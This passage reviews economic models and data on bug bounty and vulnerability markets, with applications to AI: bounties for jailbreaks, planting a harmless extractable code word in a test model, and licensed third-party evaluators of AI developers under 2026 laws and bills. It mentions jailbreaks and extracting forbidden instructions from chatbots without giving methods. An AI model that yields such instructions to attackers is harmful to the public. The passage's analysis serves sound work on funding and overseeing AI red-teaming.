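In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, Kannan and Telang (2005) asked whether such brokers leave users better off than CERT, a coordination center that relied on unpaid reports and warned everyone. Their model has one broker, one honest finder, one attacker and many users, some of whom would lose much more than others in an attack. The broker sets a reward for the finder and a subscription fee for users. The finder and the attacker then choose how hard to search for the same flaw, and users decide whether to subscribe. If the attacker finds the flaw first, he attacks all users, but if the finder does, the broker warns its subscribers.

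The broker can then make more money by leaking the flaw, because its subscribers are already safe and the danger to everyone else gives users a stronger reason to subscribe. Its most profitable fee is one that only the third of users with the most to lose will pay. By the model's formulas, a flaw that the broker buys and leaks costs users about 74% as much as an attack on all of them would, counting the damage to non-subscribers and the fees, and perhaps nobody would have found that flaw without the reward.

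The reward also makes the attacker search less, because he faces a stronger rival. Kannan and Telang found that this benefit rarely makes up for the leaks. In their model, an unregulated broker is almost always worse for users than CERT, even when nobody volunteers reports and CERT has nothing to pass on.

A rule against leaking improves the result. With such a rule, the broker does better than CERT if few people would report flaws for free, but worse if many would, because the broker's fee shuts out users whom CERT would have warned. At least while voluntary reports are scarce, the best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded body that pays finders and warns everyone for free.

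These results assume a single broker that faces no legal penalty for leaking. They don't apply directly to HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which send reports to the developer instead of selling them to subscribers. They seem more relevant to a company that collects jailbreaks and sells filters against them, since a frightening public demonstration would help its sales. The results also support government funding for finders when a flaw affects many companies and none wants to pay on behalf of the others.

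### A race between researchers and attackers

*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models the more common case of a developer that runs its own bounty. Besides the developer, the players are expert researchers, less skilled researchers and attackers. Less skilled researchers look only for minor flaws, and attackers look only for severe ones because minor flaws earn them little. Experts can look for both, but in the main version of the model they concentrate on severe flaws.

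The developer moves first, choosing a release date and two bounties, one for severe flaws and one for minor ones. A later release allows more testing and leaves fewer flaws, but reduces what the product earns. Everyone else sees these choices, then simultaneously decides how hard to search. Gal-Or and colleagues solve the game backwards, first working out how the searchers would respond to any bounty and then finding the bounty that suits the developer best.

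Searching becomes more expensive as effort rises, so that doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Each expert's best effort is

effort = K × (r + p) / [c × (n + m)]

where K is the chance that a severe flaw survived testing, p is the bounty, r is what the finder gains in reputation, and c reflects the cost of searching. There are n experts and m attackers. An attacker's effort has the same form, with his illicit gain W in place of r + p. Both sides therefore search harder when a flaw is likely or the prize is large, and less hard when they have many rivals.

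Only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it. If a researcher is first, the developer pays the bounty and repairs the flaw. If an attacker is first, the developer suffers a loss, L, which covers repairs, lawsuits, fines and lost customers. The developer also pays for reports of minor flaws and bears the cost of minor flaws that users discover. Without a bounty program, it also bears the cost of severe flaws that researchers publish without warning it.

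The first main result is that a higher bounty makes researchers more likely to win the race and attackers less likely. The second is that a bounty program raises the developer's expected profit whenever the best bounty is above zero and both sides have some chance of winning. The second result follows largely from the developer's option to set the bounty at zero, since it would choose to pay more than that only if it expected to gain.

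The size of the gain is more informative. When researchers and attackers have the same search costs, the best bounty for a severe flaw is

p = ½ (L + W − r) − c (n + m)(n + m − 1) / (2mK)

With 5 experts, 10 attackers, K = 0.5, c = 2, L = 100, W = 50 and r = 10 (money in thousands of dollars), the best bounty is $28,000. It raises the chance that a researcher finds the flaw first from 17% to 29%. The developer's expected cost from severe flaws, including the bounty, falls from about $41,300 to $39,700. The saving is only about $1,600, so a modest fixed cost for staff or platform fees would cancel it. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that such costs may lead some companies to do without a bounty program.

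Under the formula, the best bounty rises by $5,000 if a breach would cost the developer another $10,000, and falls by $5,000 if researchers gain another $10,000 worth of reputation from a report. A developer that forbids researchers to talk about their work should therefore expect to pay more in cash.

In a private program, the developer also chooses how many experts to invite. The best number in the model is about half the number of attackers, such as 5 experts against 10 attackers or 50 against 100. With more experts, each is less likely to win, so each searches less. This somewhat supports small, well-paid tests like the one Levermore proposed for about 20 people, although no AI developer knows how many attackers it faces.

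In the basic model, developers with a bounty program also release earlier, because flaws that remain after release cost them less. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that this effect weakens or disappears if the developer is slow to check reports and deploy fixes. They also left out users' losses. A program could raise profits while leaving users exposed for longer to a flaw they haven't been told about.

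### The cost of reading reports

The model counts successful discoveries but leaves out the cost of reading reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) adds that cost and a cost of participating, which represents the time, deposits or identity checks that platforms now require to discourage AI-written spam. Only researchers bear the participation cost, because attackers never submit reports.

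Researchers join until the expected payoff from searching just covers the cost of taking part. If a platform makes participation more expensive, some leave, and those who stay have fewer rivals and search harder. The developer has fewer reports to process, but attackers face less competition in finding vulnerabilities. Whether raising the cost of participation helps the developer depends on its triage burden, which is the cost of processing the reports that each unit of search effort generates.

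The main example has 10 attackers. A breach costs the developer 30 units and earns the attacker 96. The bounty stays at 20.46 while the cost of taking part rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750. The combined chances below, which follow from the paper's figures, add up to slightly more than 100% because the formula for the race is simplified.

| | Before the rules | After the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers taking part | 25.8 | 8.8 |
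| Effort by each researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total effort by researchers | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Each researcher's chance of finding the flaw first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| All researchers' combined chance | 44% | 20% |
| All attackers' combined chance | 58% | 81% |
| Developer's cost with no triage burden | 13.10 | 14.28 |
| Developer's cost with a triage burden of 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 |

Each remaining researcher works about 17% harder and wins about a third more often, but only a third as many remain, so total effort falls by 60%. A platform that tracks earnings or success per researcher would see those figures improve while the developer became less safe.

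With no triage burden, the developer saves about 2.4 units in bounties but suffers about 3.6 more in damage from attackers, so its cost rises by 1.18. With a triage burden, it also saves on triage, because total effort falls by 5.57 units. At a burden of 0.40, it saves 2.23 on triage, so its overall cost falls by 1.05. The lines cross at a burden near 0.211 (1.18 divided by 5.57), where the triage savings equal the 1.18 increase.

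The more a developer would lose in a breach, the heavier its triage burden must be before the rules are worth adopting. If a breach costs 10 units instead of 30, the crossing point falls to 0.118. If it costs 100, the crossing point rises to 0.849, and the unchanged bounty no longer attracts any researchers once the rules are in place. Oyama and colleagues also varied the other inputs and found a crossing point in all 14 cases.

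The result changes if the developer can adjust its bounty. At a triage burden of 0.20, it would respond to the rules by raising the bounty from 17.34 to 19.67, but it would keep only 42% of its researchers and its cost would still rise from 14.56 to 14.99. In the main example, the rules don't benefit such a developer at any triage burden, because it could already have reduced the number of researchers by offering a lower bounty. The case for the rules therefore depends on how slowly companies change their bounties.

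Oyama and colleagues also offer a test that developers could apply to their own records. The rules have helped if the savings on triage and bounties exceed the cost of a breach multiplied by the drop in valid severe reports. Suppose the rules save a company $300,000, but it receives two fewer such reports. The rules were worthwhile if a breach would cost less than $150,000. If a breach would cost more, the test is inconclusive, since attackers might never have found those two flaws.

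### What the race model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is worthless reports. It assumes that every report comes from someone whose searching also protects the developer, so rules can reduce triage only by driving away useful people. Real rules are supposed to stop people who submit junk, and the model leaves out this benefit. It also assumes that every report takes the same effort to process, although staff can dismiss obvious nonsense faster than they can verify a real finding. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that a filter that removed only junk would be better than a barrier for everyone, but hard to build.

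Oyama and colleagues chose these illustrative numbers to match earlier examples, and nobody has measured a real company's triage burden in the model's units. An attacker's gain of 96 is about three times a researcher's total reward, so attackers win most races in the example. In practice, attackers exploit only a few percent of the vulnerabilities that become public. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the gain so that attackers came first 5% to 50% of the time, the crossing point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A developer with a burden of 0.20 would lose from the rules in the main example but at least break even with these reduced gains.

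Researchers and attackers may also be looking for different flaws. Oyama and colleagues cite a RAND study of how often two parties independently find the same vulnerability. The rate was under 1% within 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. If researchers and attackers rarely find the same flaws, neither paying researchers nor losing them has much effect on attackers. The race model is therefore more convincing for flaws that stay in a product for years than for flaws in a chatbot that its developer replaces after a few months.

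### Planting flaws to attract researchers

Researchers may stay away because they doubt there is anything to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests planting a flaw and paying whoever finds it. The planted flaw has no value to the developer, but its prize gives researchers a better chance of being paid, and they may find real flaws while looking for it.

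In one of their examples, a developer invites two researchers to look for a flaw that has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 units to the developer, which can offer only half a unit in prizes. The researchers' search costs vary, and only those with low costs take part. If the developer offers all the prize money for the real flaw, each researcher has a 12% chance of taking part. If it offers some of the money for a planted flaw that anyone who searches will find, that chance rises to 22%. The developer's expected benefit, after paying prizes, rises from 0.088 to 0.111 units.

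One planted flaw is enough, and one that is easy to find attracts the most people for a given prize. Planting a flaw helps most when the budget is small or finding a real flaw would be very valuable. In this example, a developer with a budget above 16/17 of a unit gains nothing from planting one, because the prize for the real flaw alone can attract enough people.

Unless researchers know that the planted flaw exists, they may suspect the developer of making it up to attract free labor. The developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code and open it after the contest. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a flaw exists without revealing where it is. Gersbach and colleagues note that such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software. If they became easier to produce, they might also help a finder like Miller prove that he had a vulnerability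 to sell.

Planted flaws have two other uses that may matter more for AI. The first is triage, because a developer can start with reports from people who have found the planted flaw. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that less than 25% of submissions on major bounty platforms are valid. Planted flaws can also show how many people are searching and how far they have got, which would help an assurer interpret an absence of reports. If 40 people found the planted flaw and none reported a real one, that would be better evidence that real flaws are hard to find than if nobody had found either.

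An AI developer could hide a harmless code word in a test version of its model and reward people for extracting it. This would be safer than training the model to give dangerous answers to a secret phrase. But people who can extract a code word may not be able to get weapons instructions, so the developer would learn much about real flaws only if the planted one resembled them.

### Which assumptions hold for AI models

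Some of the assumptions hold reasonably well. Attackers have little reason to register for AI bounties, so strict rules still mostly burden honest researchers. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also update every copy at once, while a software company often has to wait for customers to install a patch. This does not apply to models that people have already downloaded.

A flaw in an AI system often stays open after someone finds it. Gal-Or and colleagues assume that an attack alerts the developer, whose repair stops further attacks. But a person who gets forbidden instructions from a chatbot may leave no visible damage, and can use the same method again. A repair may also leave close variants of the attack working. Suppose a model has 100 equally useful jailbreaks and the developer buys and blocks 10 of them. In the race model, this would count as ten dangers removed, but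 an attacker needs only one of the remaining 90, so their prospects have barely changed. A bounty is much more valuable if each report helps the developer block a whole class of attacks.

The models also assume that the developer bears the loss from an attack, but if someone uses an AI model to harm the public, much of the loss falls on other people. Suppose an attack would do $1 million of damage, of which the developer would pay $200,000. The best bounty in Gal-Or and colleagues' formula would be $400,000 lower than if the developer paid for all the damage, or zero if subtracting $400,000 would give a negative bounty. A developer can therefore follow the model exactly and still offer too small a bounty from the public's point of view. This strengthens the case for liability or public funding.

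Other inputs are hard to define for AI. An attacker's gain is easier to define for a criminal who sells stolen data than for someone who wants to make a weapon and doesn't care about money. The models also use an agreed standard to divide flaws into severe and minor ones. AI developers disagree about how to rank jailbreaks, so a researcher may not know which bounty a finding will earn. Gal-Or and colleagues note that researchers put less effort into finding severe flaws when companies sometimes downgrade reports of them.

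AI tools are also changing the cost of searching for vulnerabilities. Gal-Or and colleagues expect that if these tools help researchers and attackers equally, the race between them will speed up but otherwise change little, and that if the tools help attackers more, the optimal bounty will rise. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) adds that when possible flaws become cheap to generate, buyers have a reason to pay less for unvalidated candidates and more for validated findings.

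When reports take little effort to produce, a developer also has less control over how many it receives. In the model by Oyama and colleagues, a developer with too many reports can lower its bounty until enough researchers leave. But they point out that the recent surge in reports followed the arrival of AI tools, not a rise in bounties. Lowering the bounty might therefore drive away experts while people who can generate a report in minutes keep submitting them.

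## Models of private evaluators licensed by government

In the models above, a developer can offer a low bounty or none, even if the public would bear most of the harm from an attack. A regulatory market removes that choice by legally requiring AI companies to buy oversight from government-licensed evaluators. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed such markets for AI in 2019.

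### What government sets and what companies buy

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) describes the proposal, then tests it with a mathematical model. The government might require, for example, that a model give no useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and leave evaluators to decide how to test for this. A company couldn't deploy an advanced system without an evaluator, and would have to do what its evaluator required. Evaluators might also have the power to impose fines, order audits or revoke licenses.

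*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that the evaluators may be businesses or non-profit organizations. They compete for clients, so one that invents a cheaper or more accurate test can win business from its rivals. This gives evaluators a reason to keep up with new AI capabilities, whereas a government agency has no rivals and may take years to revise a detailed rule. The government would still need to monitor the industry itself to know whether the targets it sets make sense and whether the evaluators are enforcing them.

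The main objection is that companies will shop for the most lenient evaluator. If one evaluator spends six weeks on each model and often delays releases, while another approves most models in two days, the second will probably get more clients. Bova and colleagues themselves expect AI companies to pay more to evaluators they think will judge them favorably. They hope that having many evaluators would make it hard for a company to collude with most of them, but a company needs only one lenient evaluator.

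The proposed remedy is to check outcomes and withdraw the licenses of evaluators whose clients fall short. This should work well when failures are common and visible, but the most serious AI failures may be rare. If a lenient evaluator has five clients, each with a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year, the first failure would take about ten years, on average. To identify such an evaluator sooner, the government would have to test some approved models itself or consider flaws that outsiders find in them.

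### A race between companies and a choice for evaluators

Bova and colleagues asked how the government should pay evaluators so that they do careful work. Their model has 50 evaluators, 50 AI companies, and a government that sets the rules. Each evaluator first decides whether to invest in good staff and tools. In the main example, this investment costs 1 unit and gives the evaluator a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while evaluators that don't invest catch none.

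Companies see what their evaluator has chosen and then respond. Some always develop AI safely, some never do, and others do so only when they face a high-quality evaluator.

The companies race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that would lose it the prize. By the model's formulas, with a low-quality evaluator, two safe companies earn 49 units each. If one of them becomes unsafe, it earns 60 and its rival loses 1. If both are unsafe, they earn 30 each. Each company therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, although both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

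A high-quality evaluator changes this by slowing any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one. An unsafe company with a safe rival then earns about 44 instead of 60, less than the 49 it would earn by staying safe.

Evaluators and companies tend to copy whoever earns more in their own group. Occasionally one of them tries a different strategy at random, but this is so rare that each new strategy has either taken over its group or died out before the next one appears. The market therefore spends nearly all its time in one of six states, with all evaluators making the same choice and all companies following the same strategy. Bova and colleagues calculated how likely each change of state is, and used this to work out how much time the market spends in each state in the long run.

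### Why paying only for catches fails

The study compares two ways for the government to pay evaluators. A bounty incentive pays them only when they catch an unsafe company. A vigilant incentive pays them regularly, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that they missed an unsafe company. The table shows what an evaluator earns, after subtracting the cost of its investment, when the payment is 1.2 units.

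| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality evaluator | Bounty, low-quality evaluator | Vigilant, high-quality evaluator | Vigilant, low-quality evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality evaluator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the investment even when every company is unsafe, but raising it would not sustain investment either. At 2 units, a high-quality evaluator facing unsafe companies would earn 0.2, so evaluators would start to invest. Companies would notice and begin to behave safely. With no violations to catch, the evaluators would lose 1 unit each and stop investing, and the conditional companies would become unsafe again. A bounty of 200 would fail in the same way, because evaluators cannot collect it when companies are safe.

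In the long run, low-quality evaluators oversee unsafe companies, and neither group has much reason to change. This may be worse than having no evaluators, because the public sees a licensed evaluator and assumes the companies are being checked. Bova and colleagues add that evaluators paid only for catching violations have a reason to exaggerate or invent them, particularly when companies are behaving well.

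Vigilant incentives work better because they reward an evaluator for deterring unsafe behavior. When companies follow the conditional strategy, a high-quality evaluator keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a low-quality one loses the payment and earns nothing. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of high-quality work, which is 1 unit here. The payment would have to be larger if low-quality evaluators sometimes caught unsafe companies, because they would then keep the money more often. If they caught half, the payment would have to exceed 1.33.

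Vigilant incentives don't work perfectly even in the model. When companies are safe out of habit, a low-quality evaluator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so evaluators may cut back on quality and unsafe behavior can return. Investing in quality is also unprofitable when all companies are unsafe. A payment above about 2.8 would fix this second problem, but evaluators would then slow companies down even where faster development is better for society in the model.

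Bova and colleagues prefer a regulatory market to direct regulation because of that last concern. In their model, a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate deters more unsafe behavior but also keeps punishing companies when the risks are low, whereas private evaluators stop investing when they can't change what companies do. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the government regulator never adjusts its effort.

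### What the model assumes

The model can't settle the main objection to regulatory markets, because it assigns each company an evaluator instead of letting the company choose one. It also leaves out collusion, which Bova and colleagues acknowledge could make such a market worse than no regulation.

It also assumes that the government always finds out when an evaluator has missed an unsafe company. If the government found out only a quarter of the time, a low-quality evaluator facing conditional companies would keep its payment three times in four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units, rather than 1, to make investment worthwhile. Vigilant incentives therefore require the government to be good at detecting unsafe AI itself, even though it hires evaluators partly to do that detection.

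The basic model of Bova and colleagues assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. In an illustrative case, where language models have a disaster risk of around 50% and neglecting safety gives a fourfold speed advantage, they conclude that a regulatory market would mostly bring overregulation. But few people would accept a 50% risk of disaster in exchange for speed if they might be among the victims. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology sooner, regulatory markets look much better.

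Imitation is another questionable assumption, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they may plan ahead instead of copying their peers. But the finding about bounties doesn't depend on imitation. An evaluator that thinks one step ahead never buys good tests, because it can see that they would make its clients behave and eliminate its income.

### Does this count against paying researchers per flaw?

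It does count against some bounties that are meant to deter misconduct. For instance, bounty hunters who are paid only a share of fines would earn nothing once the threat of detection made everyone obey the law.

The result applies less to a developer's own bounty program. In the model, an unsafe company knows it is cutting corners and behaves better when a competent evaluator arrives. But most flaws that researchers report are mistakes the developer didn't know about, so it can't remove them just because someone is looking. The developer also doesn't know how hard the public is searching, so it couldn't relax whenever the searchers did. Researchers can move to another program when one runs out of flaws, while an evaluator may have spent heavily on tests for a few clients. New models also keep introducing new flaws.

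Part of the problem does carry over, because a bounty attracts less searching as flaws become harder to find. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a $20,000 flaw in a month's work, and repairs reduce that chance to 1%. The expected reward falls from $2,000 to $200, so the researcher will probably leave, just when an assurer would most like evidence that few flaws remain. The developer could raise the bounty or pay people for searching, as an ordinary contract does. The planted flaws that Gersbach and colleagues proposed are a compromise, because they let researchers earn something even when there is no real flaw to find.

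Bova and colleagues also warn against rating evaluators by how many violations they catch, since this would be another form of bounty. Ranking individual researchers by their accepted reports makes the same mistake. Someone who spends a month thoroughly testing a sound system gets no credit, even though the work produced useful evidence.

### Laws and bills in 2026

California's SB 813 began fairly close to Hadfield and Clark's design. In the early versions recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, with each approval lasting three years. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This presumption would have given companies a strong reason to buy certification without forcing them to.

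Legislators dropped both provisions, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a weaker bill on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. These organizations may take money from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require any company to hire one, and courts may consider an audit as evidence but needn't treat it as conclusive, so the approved organizations may have few customers.

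Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It requires the state to create a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from checking AI systems for compliance with state law. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argued that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were ready.

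Illinois has done more to create demand. A law signed on July 6, 2026 requires leading AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, but the auditors check whether each company follows its own published safety framework, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that promises less therefore has an easier audit. The trade group NetChoice (2026) opposed the bill, arguing that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for these audits. NetChoice represents companies that would rather avoid the audits, but its point about methods is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also describes reliable AI evaluations as notoriously difficult to build.

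The House *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, is the closest bill to a full regulatory market. The Commerce Department would license evaluators, and developers would have to hire one if they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. At least every six months, the evaluator would report to the government and the developer at the same time on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low.

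The bill's rule for revoking licenses resembles a vigilant incentive. An evaluator would lose its license if an AI model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. The future fees it would lose correspond to the payment that the government takes back under a vigilant incentive. Suppose careful work costs $10 million a year more than a superficial check, and a license is worth $30 million in future profit. The rule then gives an evaluator enough reason to be careful only if superficial work carries more than a one-in-three chance each year of losing the license. The exception for problems already identified might encourage evaluators to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness.

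Licensed evaluators would mainly have to fear losing their license, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on how many evaluators exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are from the AI industry. This information would help show whether companies had a real choice of competent evaluators or were shopping for lenient ones.

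California may yet add the requirement that SB 813 lacks. On November 18, 2026, the state recommended that the government set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

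## What data from bounty programs show about price and supply

A higher bounty makes researchers search harder in their race against attackers. How much harder depends on how many skilled people there are and what else they could do with their time, so the effect has to be measured. The best evidence so far comes from a large increase in Google's bounties.

### Google's pay rise of July 2024

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's main bounty program, which covers services such as Search and YouTube. The program's rewards had barely changed since 2013, but in July 2024 Google raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards rose most for flaws in the most sensitive services and stayed the same for flaws in the least important services.

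The study used Google's internal records and counted distinct vulnerabilities, since most reports to Google don't lead to one. From January 2023 to December 2024, 487 researchers found 957 bugs in the main program. For comparison, the team used two smaller Google programs whose posted rewards didn't change, one for abuse of Google's products and one for open-source software. In those programs, 199 researchers found 367 bugs. The team left out bugs from special grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at top researchers.

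After the pay rise, the main program received an average of 12.94 more bugs a month, going from about 37 to about 50. The comparison programs went from 14.9 to 16.5. This doesn't prove that the money caused the increase, because the main program might have been growing anyway. To account for that, Wang and colleagues fitted one straight line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to the later ones, and measured the gap between the lines in July. The gap was 13.06 bugs, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.51 to 28.63, so the true effect could have been zero. A test for a change in slope was also inconclusive. There were only six months of data after the pay rise, and a bug can take months to find, so even a real effect might not have appeared as a sudden jump.

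Google's launch of a separate bounty program for its Cloud products in October 2024, with similar rewards and its own publicity, also complicates the findings. The study counts the two programs as one. Without the Cloud bugs, which had made up roughly 40% of the earlier total, the overall count did not rise. That isn't decisive either, because a large grant in December drew top researchers away from the main program but not from the Cloud one. The number of the most valuable bugs still rose without Cloud.

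### From percentages to an elasticity

Elasticity of supply is the percentage change in flaws reported divided by the percentage change in the reward. Google's reviewers mark a bug "high merit" when its report is exceptionally good. After Google raised its rewards, the number of high-merit bugs rose by 211% and the average reward for one rose by 157%, so the elasticity was 211 / 157 = 1.34. At that rate, paying 10% more brings about 13% more high-merit bugs.

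For bugs that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.24. One possible reason is that researchers can put more work into a report but can't make a severe flaw exist. For all bugs, the elasticity was 0.206, with an interval from 0.088 to 0.451.

Low elasticity makes extra bugs expensive, because the company also pays the higher price for bugs it would have received anyway. Suppose a company buys 100 severe bugs a year at $5,000 each, then doubles the price. With an elasticity of 0.24, it receives 124 bugs and pays $1.24 million instead of $500,000, so the 24 extra bugs cost about $31,000 each. That may still be cheap compared with a serious breach. Even for Google's high-merit bugs, the study's percentages imply that total spending rose about eightfold and each extra bug cost about 3.3 times the old price.

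The study measures price by what Google paid per bug, not by what it advertised. In the comparison programs, average pay rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, although the advertised rewards had hardly changed, most likely because the mix of bugs was different. In the main program, too, part of the increase in average pay probably came from researchers finding better bugs. The overall figure of 0.206 may therefore understate how strongly researchers responded to the new price list.

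The estimate for the most sensitive services, which Google calls Tier 0, is the least certain. An earlier version of the paper put the elasticity at 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The monthly averages imply only about 6 such bugs in the 18 months before the pay rise and 20 in the six months after it. If there had happened to be 3 bugs before the rise instead of 6, the same calculation would give an elasticity of about 15, and with 10 it would give 4. The number of Tier 0 bugs almost certainly rose, but the estimate is too imprecise to set a price with. The same version gave 2.16 for high-merit bugs, so the later figure of 1.34 is also uncertain.

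The effect of higher rewards may also fade. In figures through September 2025, the total was still growing, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find after researchers reported so many in late 2024. If so, the results from the first six months partly reflect how quickly researchers cleared a backlog, and another pay rise of the same size would have less effect.

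### Veterans moved and a few strong newcomers arrived

Veterans (people who had submitted to the program before the pay rise) did not drive the increase in the total. Their share of all bugs was no higher than in earlier half-years. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before, which suggests they moved to harder targets.

Newcomers found more bugs of every kind, although the number of people joining each month in 2024 did not clearly grow. Most newcomers never find a valid bug. The increase came from a small group who were unusually productive in their first six months, and no single person was responsible for it. These people may have brought better skills or tools, or worked longer because the pay was better. Some may also have come from other companies' programs.

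A single company's elasticity can be much higher than its industry's. As far as Wang and colleagues could tell, no major competing program changed its rewards much during the period, so Google became more attractive relative to its rivals. If ten AI developers all tripled their rewards at once, they couldn't all attract specialists from one another. They would have to persuade people to leave other work or train for the job, which would probably take longer and cost more.

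The study explains the pattern with two types of researcher. Incidental researchers come across bugs during their ordinary work or as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but tripling the payment won't lead them to come across more bugs. Professional researchers rely on bounties for much of their income and choose targets with payment in mind. The data fit this explanation but don't cover researchers' jobs or their work for other companies, so the study can't confirm it.

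### Why HackerOne's figures look so different

An earlier study, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), is less encouraging about the effect of raising bounties. It analyzed programs on HackerOne, where Ng worked, from August 2014 to January 2020. The data contain more than 3,800 monthly observations of individual programs and over 50,000 valid reports. For the median program, which received four valid reports a month, the study estimated an elasticity of reports with respect to bounties of between 0.1 and 0.2. This implies that doubling the bounty would bring only about half a report more each month.

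Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers mostly work for reasons other than money, such as experience, reputation or altruism. If so, small companies could benefit from a bounty program without paying much. A company's revenue and fame made little difference to the number of reports it received.

Google's overall elasticity of 0.206 is almost the same as the HackerOne estimate. The two studies seem to disagree only because one of them also examines the most valuable bugs separately. If a program receives 95 ordinary bugs, with an elasticity of 0.15, and 5 exceptional ones, with an elasticity of 1.34, doubling the pay adds about 14 ordinary bugs and 7 exceptional ones. The total rises by only 21%, even though the number of exceptional bugs more than doubles, so counting only the total would understate the effect of higher pay on the most valuable bugs.

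HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new hackers care least about price because they want exposure, while the best hackers care more because they have other opportunities. The median HackerOne bounty was $367. At prices that low, an increase from $300 to $600 may have little effect on supply, because people who want practice would take part anyway and specialists would still not be interested.

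The HackerOne estimate doesn't account for severity. A month with one severe bug may have a higher average bounty and fewer reports than a month with ten trivial bugs. This makes high pay look less effective than it is, and Sridhar and Ng say their figure is probably too low. They used statistical methods to separate cause from effect for two other factors, the arrival of new programs and the time companies take to fix bugs, but not for the bounty itself. Even their best model left about 60% of the variation in reports unexplained.

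More troubling for assurance, the same study found that programs receive fewer valid reports as they age. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th, a large drop given that a typical program receives four. Fewer reports don't show that the software has become safer. Adding new systems to a program's scope would bring in new bugs, but the data didn't record scope.

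### More searchers, mostly the same bugs

Supply can also grow without a pay rise. In spring 2020 the pandemic put many people out of work, and some turned to bounty hunting. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses Bugcrowd records to compare March to May of 2020 with the same months in other years. In the table, valid reports include duplicates, which usually earn nothing.

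| March to May | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All reports | 21,157 | 53,098 | 30,955 |
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 | 10,195 |
| Distinct flaws | 3,444 | 4,232 | 3,821 |
| Share of valid reports that earned a reward | 36% | 16% | 37% |
| Average reward per valid report | about $360 | $122 | $319 |

Valid reports rose by 172% in 2020, but distinct flaws rose by only 23%, compared with 21% the year before. The gap was widest in programs open to everyone, where valid reports more than tripled, from 5,417 to 17,429, while distinct flaws rose only from 1,109 to 1,145. Almost all the additional flaws came from private, invitation-only programs, and the number of active private programs had nearly doubled.

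A finder with a valid report now had about a one-in-six chance of payment, down from better than one in three. Newcomers who had joined in spring 2020 submitted 89% fewer reports a year later, a much steeper drop than in earlier groups. These figures include programs that award only reputation points. In programs that paid money, the share of valid reports that earned a reward fell by 30% instead of 55%.

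Zrahia and colleagues argue that the platform had too few programs rather than too few researchers. They calculate that researchers would have found more than twice as many distinct flaws if companies had opened enough new programs to keep the paid share at 36 to 37%. That assumes the newcomers would have done as well on new targets as earlier researchers had. They might have at first, because new programs contain easy bugs that nobody has reported. But researchers who joined in 2020 earned a reward for only 7% of their valid reports that year, so most of them were finding flaws that others could find too. With more programs, researchers would probably have found many more easy flaws, but not nearly as many additional hard ones.

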